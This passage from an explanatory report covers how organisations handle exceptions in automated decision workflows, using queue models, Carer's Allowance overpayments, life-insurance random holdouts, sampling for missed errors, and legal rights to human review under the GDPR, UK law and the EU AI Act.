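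The government funded the department to examine every alert from 2025–26. According to *Carer's Allowance* (Timms, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, a 27% increase in resources had cleared the backlog by November 2025. Schofield said in January 2026 that staff now dealt with alerts within days. The department accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations from an independent review of the overpayments, in full or in part, in its *Government Response*.

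The number of people in debt did not fall as staff cleared the alerts. In April 2026, about 88,800 people in England and Wales owed money because of their earnings, according to another written answer, *Carer's Allowance* (Western, 2026). That is slightly more than the 86,900 reported in February 2025, possibly because staff found old overpayments as they worked through the backlog.

### Five responses to a surge

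The table applies several responses to the earlier two-hour surge, again ignoring random variation.

| Response | Cases left after the surge | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| A second reviewer from the start until the queue is empty | 20 | 1.8 |
| Escalating a third fewer cases during the surge | 20 | 20 |
| Settling 30 related cases with one review | 11 | 11 |
| Accepting no new cases after the surge until the queue is empty | 40 | 4 |
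| Reviewing the most harmful cases first | 40 | 40 |

Extra staff help so much because they widen the small margin by which reviews outpace arrivals. Even if a second reviewer joined only after the surge, the two would clear the backlog in 3.6 hours. But the organisation needs trained people who can start at short notice. Asking the existing reviewer to work faster is a poor substitute, since tired or hurried reviewers miss more problems.

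When exceptions arrive faster than people can review them, it makes sense to escalate fewer by lowering the escalation threshold, the confidence level below which the software sends a case to a person. Each extra case delays the others. In the model with 9 arrivals an hour, one more case adds about 10 hours of waiting in total, only one of them its own. If each hour of waiting costs 1, a review costs 5 and a mistake costs 100, including the waiting in the cost formula lowers the threshold from 95% to 85%. However, whatever caused the surge may also have made the software's probabilities unreliable. For example, a model trained without blackout data may be most confident in the cases it gets wrong during a blackout.

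Batching related cases saves work if one answer fits them all. When Waymo marks a region as having a blackout, it no longer needs to answer many similar questions one at a time. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that the benefits department's software gave each employee one case at a time, so employees couldn't batch similar ones.

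A wrong answer can also affect every case in a batch. The department's guidance on averaging irregular earnings was faulty for ten years, and the department is now reassessing more than 200,000 cases, according to *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (Timms, 2026). It expects to reduce, cancel or refund debts for about 25,000 carers. A reviewer should therefore check a few cases individually before applying one decision to a large batch.

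Slowing intake works only if the organisation controls intake. Waymo could stop offering rides, but the department can't stop carers from earning money. Pausing also inconveniences customers, so the best time to pause is when the queue starts growing unusually fast. Waymo's new alert could let it act sooner than it did in December.

### Which cases should come first?

Ranking cases can reduce the harm done while people wait, though it doesn't shorten the queue. The department ranked its alerts by how likely they were to change a carer's award, using only the type of alert and how often the carer was paid. Sayce found little sign that this worked. When the share of alerts that staff processed rose from about half to 76%, the share of investigations that found an overpayment stayed at around 29%. If the ranking had put the most promising cases first, a smaller share of the additional investigations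 should have found overpayments.

The ranking ignored how far a carer's pay exceeded the limit. The department reasoned that any excess ends the entitlement, so the weekly overpayment is the same whether the excess is £1 or £100. But the size of the excess could help predict whether there is an overpayment, because a carer who is £5 over is more likely than one who is £100 over to have enough deductible expenses to get back under the limit.

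A better ranking would estimate how much harm a review now would prevent. Suppose one carer has a 90% chance of being over the limit but will leave the job in a week. Another has a 30% chance but will stay in the job for another year. Reviewing the first case promptly prevents an expected overpayment of about £74 (0.9 × £81.90), and reviewing the second prevents about £1,278 (0.3 × 52 × £81.90). Ranking by probability alone would put them in the wrong order. If some reviews take much longer than others, it makes sense to divide the harm prevented by the time needed.

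Even a good ranking can leave some cases at the bottom indefinitely. The department's software deleted a case after 187 days without action, but a new alert about the same person restarted the count. Sayce heard of one alert that had been in the system for more than five years. An organisation can avoid this by moving cases up the list as they age or reserving some reviews each day for the oldest.

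### What to do while nobody answers

While a case is waiting, the software can do nothing, take a safe default or proceed with its own decision. The best choice depends partly on how long the queue is. Suppose a review costs 5, each hour of waiting costs 1, a mistake costs 100, and a safe default, such as a temporary limit on an account, costs 7. The software has a 90% chance of being right in this case.

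| Expected wait | Wait for a reviewer | Safe default | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 hours | 15 | 7 | 10 |

Waiting is the best option if the reviewer will answer within an hour, but the worst if the answer will take ten hours. If there were no safe default, the software should proceed without an answer in the ten-hour case, even though it was right to escalate in the one-hour case. A rule for unanswered cases should therefore include a time limit based on how much harm the delay would do.

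A life insurance application with contradictory records can wait for a reviewer, because a few days' delay usually does little harm and a policy is hard to cancel. But waiting was a poor option for the patients in the Philadelphia trial who urgently needed a blocked drug.

A safe default has to be safe in the situation where the software will use it. Stopping is usually safe for an unsure car, but less so in the middle of an intersection during a power cut. Pulling over where there is room would be better, and Waymo eventually told its fleet to do this. Its later changes let cars proceed more often without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings offer some support for those changes, although a remote worker may have approved some of them.

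Proceeding is reasonable when delay is harmful and a mistake would do little damage or be easy to reverse. The benefits department in effect chose to proceed by continuing to pay carers while their alerts waited. Suspending every payment would have been worse, since three quarters of investigations found no overpayment. But any overpayment grew every week, and the carers often didn't know their earnings were in question.

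The department could have told carers that they might be over the limit. In a pilot from July to September 2024, it sent more than 3,500 text messages to carers whose alerts suggested that they were. Nearly 2,000 replied, and the department identified about 2,500 overpayments. That is a much higher share than its investigations usually found, though it may have chosen carers who were more likely to be over the limit. A text message lets the carer report a change or cut their hours before the debt grows, even though it doesn't settle the case.

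An organisation can also make unanswered cases less harmful by changing the rule behind them. Lanyon reports in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* that, from 2030–31, carers will lose £1 of Carer's Allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit. Someone who earns £1 too much every week for a year would then owe £52, even if nobody looked at the alert.

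## How can missed exceptions be found afterwards?

When a workflow misses an exception, it produces no alert, so missed exceptions can't be counted the way the Department for Work and Pensions could count the Carer's Allowance alerts it left unread.

An insurer can estimate how many exceptions its software missed by checking a random sample of the claims the software didn't escalate. Suppose the software pays 800 of 1,000 claims and escalates the other 200, and reviewers find that 30 of those 200 are exceptions. An employee then checks 100 of the 800 paid claims at random and finds three that the software should have escalated. That suggests about 24 missed exceptions among the 800, so the software caught about 30 of 54, or 56%. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could be from about 31% to 86%. Without the sample, the insurer would know about only the 30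 escalated exceptions and would calculate a catch rate of 100%.

### Selective labels

An organisation learns the right answer only for cases that an earlier decision selected, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have turned up for trial. Similarly, a bank learns which of its borrowers repay, but not which of the applicants it refused would have done so. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a medical version called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they chose to examine further.

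Statistical corrections can help if every kind of case has some chance of review. If an insurer reviews one in ten small claims at random, each reviewed claim can count as ten. But if it never reviews small claims, it has no results to scale up. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a judge may also act on facts that are not recorded.

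A random sample avoids both difficulties, because every case can enter it and nobody's judgement affects which ones do.

### Random holdouts, step by step

The random holdouts that life insurers use to estimate mortality slippage work roughly like this.

1. The software applies all its rules and records the offer it would make.
2. A random draw picks, say, one in 20 of the applicants it would accept.
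3. These applicants have the medical examination and the blood and urine tests anyway.
4. An underwriter uses the full results to put each applicant in a risk class, the group that determines the price.
5. The insurer compares the underwriter's classes with the software's and estimates how much the differences will add to death claims.

Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends drawing the random sample after all the rules have run. If the insurer draws it earlier, part of the sample will be applicants who would have gone to an underwriter anyway.

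The table shows invented results for 400 holdouts.

| Software's class | Underwriter: best | Underwriter: standard | Underwriter: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 230 | 40 | 5 |
| Standard | 15 | 100 | 10 |

The software and the underwriter agree on 330 applicants, or 82.5%. Munich Re describes a common way to estimate slippage from such results, which is to compare the deaths expected under each set of classes. Suppose people in the standard class are 1.5 times as likely to die during the policy as people in the best class, and high-risk people four times as likely. If each best-class applicant counts as 1, the software's classes add up to 462.5 and the underwriter's to 515, so slippage is about 11%.

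The 15 high-risk applicants add 40 to the total, twice the 20 added by the 40 applicants who were one class too low. The 15 people the software put in too expensive a class reduce the total by 7.5, and the kidney donor could be one of them. Slippage treats her overpayment as a partial offset to other people's underpayments, so an insurer that wants to find customers like her has to count them separately.

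### Checks after the policy starts

Insurers also audit policies they have already issued, usually by getting a statement from the customer's doctor or an electronic health record. *Accelerated Underwriting: Mortality Slippage Study and Monitoring Best Practices* (Seeman and Herzog, Munich Re, 2024) combines data from both kinds of check, covering more than 33,000 people in 30 American programmes between 2013 and 2023. In 81% of cases, the check gave the same risk class as the accelerated process. Munich Re's follow-up, *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, gives separate figures for the two methods.

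| | Random holdouts | Audits after issue |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated mortality slippage | 12% | 15% |

The audits found fewer errors than the holdouts but more slippage, because more of the errors they found were serious. Medical records are better at revealing undisclosed illnesses and drug or alcohol problems. Holdouts more often reveal differences of one or two classes, and they found nine times as many people whom the accelerated process had classed too harshly. Holdouts are also better at identifying smokers, since insurers' laboratories test for a by-product of nicotine and many doctors don't record smoking. About 40% of the tobacco users in the data had not admitted their use.

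Applicants can also withdraw from a holdout. In a 2022 survey that Seeman and Herzog cite, an average of 10% withdrew, and those with something to hide had the most reason to do so. The results may therefore leave out the worst cases, which is the selective-labels problem again. SCOR, another reinsurer, suggests tracking how many people withdraw and at what stage.

Neither method is likely to find the accountant who plans to row across the Atlantic, because an audit can only find exceptions that the fuller process would have found, and her blood tests and medical records are normal.

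The number of errors is also a poor guide to their cost. In Hu and Kocisak (2026), *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, a 35-year-old man applies for $250,000 of cover for 20 years, and the software puts him in a much better class than full underwriting would. The mistake costs the insurer $69 in today's money, which may well be less than it saves by skipping the tests. The same mistake on an older applicant with a larger policy could cost far more.

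In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 59% of life insurers used random holdouts and 14% used no checks of either kind. Insurers can also compare actual deaths with their assumptions, but this is slow. At a seminar, the Society of Actuaries (2019) reported that 14 of 24 insurers didn't know how deaths among applicants who skipped the tests compared with their assumptions. Seven of the other ten had seen more deaths than they assumed.

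### How many cases to check

Suppose an insurer checks 300 randomly chosen claims that were processed without human review and finds no errors. If 1% of all such claims were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, after n checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

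The calculation is the same for 50,000 claims a year as for 5 million, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. But an error rate of 1% across 5 million claims means 50,000 wrong decisions, so even a low rate can mean a lot of harm.

It also assumes that the person checking notices every error. A checker who misses half of them would have to check 600 claims and find no errors to support the same conclusion. Missed errors are a concern here because errors are rare and the software has already marked every case as normal.

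Rare errors need much larger samples.

| Share of cases with the error | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Suppose that in a year the software overpays 1,000 of 100,000 claims by $100 each and another ten by $500,000 each. The small errors cost $100,000 in total and the large ones $5 million. A random sample of 300 claims will almost certainly include a small error but has only a 3% chance of including a large one.

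If eight of the ten large errors are among the 2,000 biggest claims, the insurer can do better by sampling 300 of those, which gives it a 73% chance of finding at least one. Checking all 2,000 would find all eight but miss the other two. Targeting works only if somebody has a good idea of where the errors are, so it is least useful for exceptions nobody foresaw. A targeted sample also overstates the workflow's overall error rate unless the insurer adjusts for how it chose the cases. It therefore makes sense to keep a small random sample as well.

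Munich Re suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year. That is enough to estimate slippage, but not to find a mistake that affects one applicant in 10,000.

### Monitoring for drift

A workflow can also get worse after a good audit because the cases change, which is called drift. Seeman and Herzog found that slippage had risen over time, partly because new programmes had joined the data. But among programmes with several consecutive years of data, increases were also more common than decreases.

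One suggested explanation is that applicants may misreport their health more as word spreads that some policies require no tests. This is plausible, but undisclosed smoking fell in about as many individual programmes as it rose in, so smokers probably don't explain the whole trend.

The easiest way to detect drift is to compare new cases with old ones, for example by tracking applicants' ages or the share who say they smoke. This can give a warning within days, because nobody has to wait for the right answers. However, if more smokers start to lie, the data will show fewer smokers and the applicants will look healthier. The comparison can also raise a false alarm. For example, an advertising campaign may attract many younger customers whom the software handles well.

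Repeating the random audit measures the error rate directly, but is slow to detect a change. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, an insurer that checks 300 cases a quarter would expect to find 12 errors instead of six, a rise that could easily be due to chance. It would need to check about 1,100 cases in each quarter to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

### Running a new system silently

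An organisation can test a new system by running it beside the old one and recording its decisions without acting on them. If the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 claims, reviewers can read all 300 to see which system was right, and they may find exceptions the old system has missed for years.

A random sample of the other 9,700 claims also needs checking, because the two systems may make the same mistake. If both treat every kidney operation as a sign of disease, both will be wrong about the donor. A silent trial also can't show how people will respond once the new system is in use. Applicants may answer differently, and reviewers may trust the system too much.

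Munich Re similarly had underwriters assess more than 800 past applications with different amounts of evidence and note what changed when they added an electronic health record. With the records, the share of applications that could get a decision without further tests rose from 68% to 79%. The records also identified applicants who would have received an accelerated offer but should have been declined (4%) or sent to an underwriter (8%). The test didn't delay any applicants because their applications had already been processed.

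### What to do with a discovery

Finding the kidney donor helps only her unless the insurer also changes the workflow. It could add a question about the reason for the surgery and escalate anyone who answers "donation". Before using the new rule, the insurer should test it on past applications. This would show how many unnecessary escalations to expect, and might turn up earlier donors who are still paying the surcharge.

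Adding one donor to a statistical model's 100,000 training cases will probably change nothing. A written rule is more reliable until the insurer has collected more examples. The insurer can also rerun the donor's application after every update to check that the mistake hasn't returned, but none of these measures will find new kinds of exceptions.

Munich Re reports that some insurers run holdouts without a clear way to use the findings to improve their rules, so applicants put up with the tests and the insurers learn little.

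### The right to ask for a person

The donor knows why she had the surgery, so she could correct the mistake faster than any audit. But she can do so only if she knows the software used the surgery to set her price and can reach someone with the authority to change it. Several laws are meant to ensure both.

According to the law firm Noerr, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

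The word "solely" in Article 22 left a possible loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans, so it could argue that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court relied on the German court's account that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A human step that hardly ever changes the result may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

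People protected by Article 22 can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case about this right. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. Without an explanation, she could hardly find the mistake in the check.

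Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes Britain's move from banning most such decisions to allowing them with safeguards. The new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took full effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a British life insurer that decides applications automatically from medical answers needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

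*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, counts a decision as having meaningful human involvement only if a trained person with the authority to change it considers the individual case before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't meet this standard. Having people decide a random 5% of cases can reveal how often the software is wrong, but the other 95% of applicants don't get a human decision.

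The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess people for credit, life insurance or public benefits. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits and override it. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duty did not change.

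In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance within Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, often require approval before treatment. If a patient appeals a refusal and the plan upholds it, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to request it, whether software or a person made the original decision. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in managed plans under Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review. Government inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage plans examine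 appeals more carefully, though the markets also differ in other ways.

### Most people never appeal

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people challenge. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports results for all insurers and for both human and automated decisions.

| Stage | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Requests fully or partly refused | 4.1 million |
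| Refusals appealed | 11.5% |
| Appeals that fully or partly succeeded | 80.7% |

About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while patients and doctors left some 3.6 million refusals unchallenged. If appeals against those had succeeded just as often, they would have reversed another 2.9 million refusals. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If only one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, the number would be about 360,000. We can't tell from appeals which estimate is closer, because they are selective labels too.

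A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had, because the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The case would still be a missed exception if the software or employee could have asked for the document instead of refusing the request.

Appeal rates also vary, from 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. A low rate may mean that a company makes good decisions or that its customers find it too hard to appeal. People who doubt they can win may not try, and under Robodebt, people without old payslips had little evidence to appeal with. People who gain from a mistake, such as the rower with her cheap policy, have no reason to complain.

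An insurer could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. With a sample of 1,000, it could estimate to within about 3 percentage points the share of these refusals that it should reverse. The reviewers would need to phone the doctors for any missing documents.
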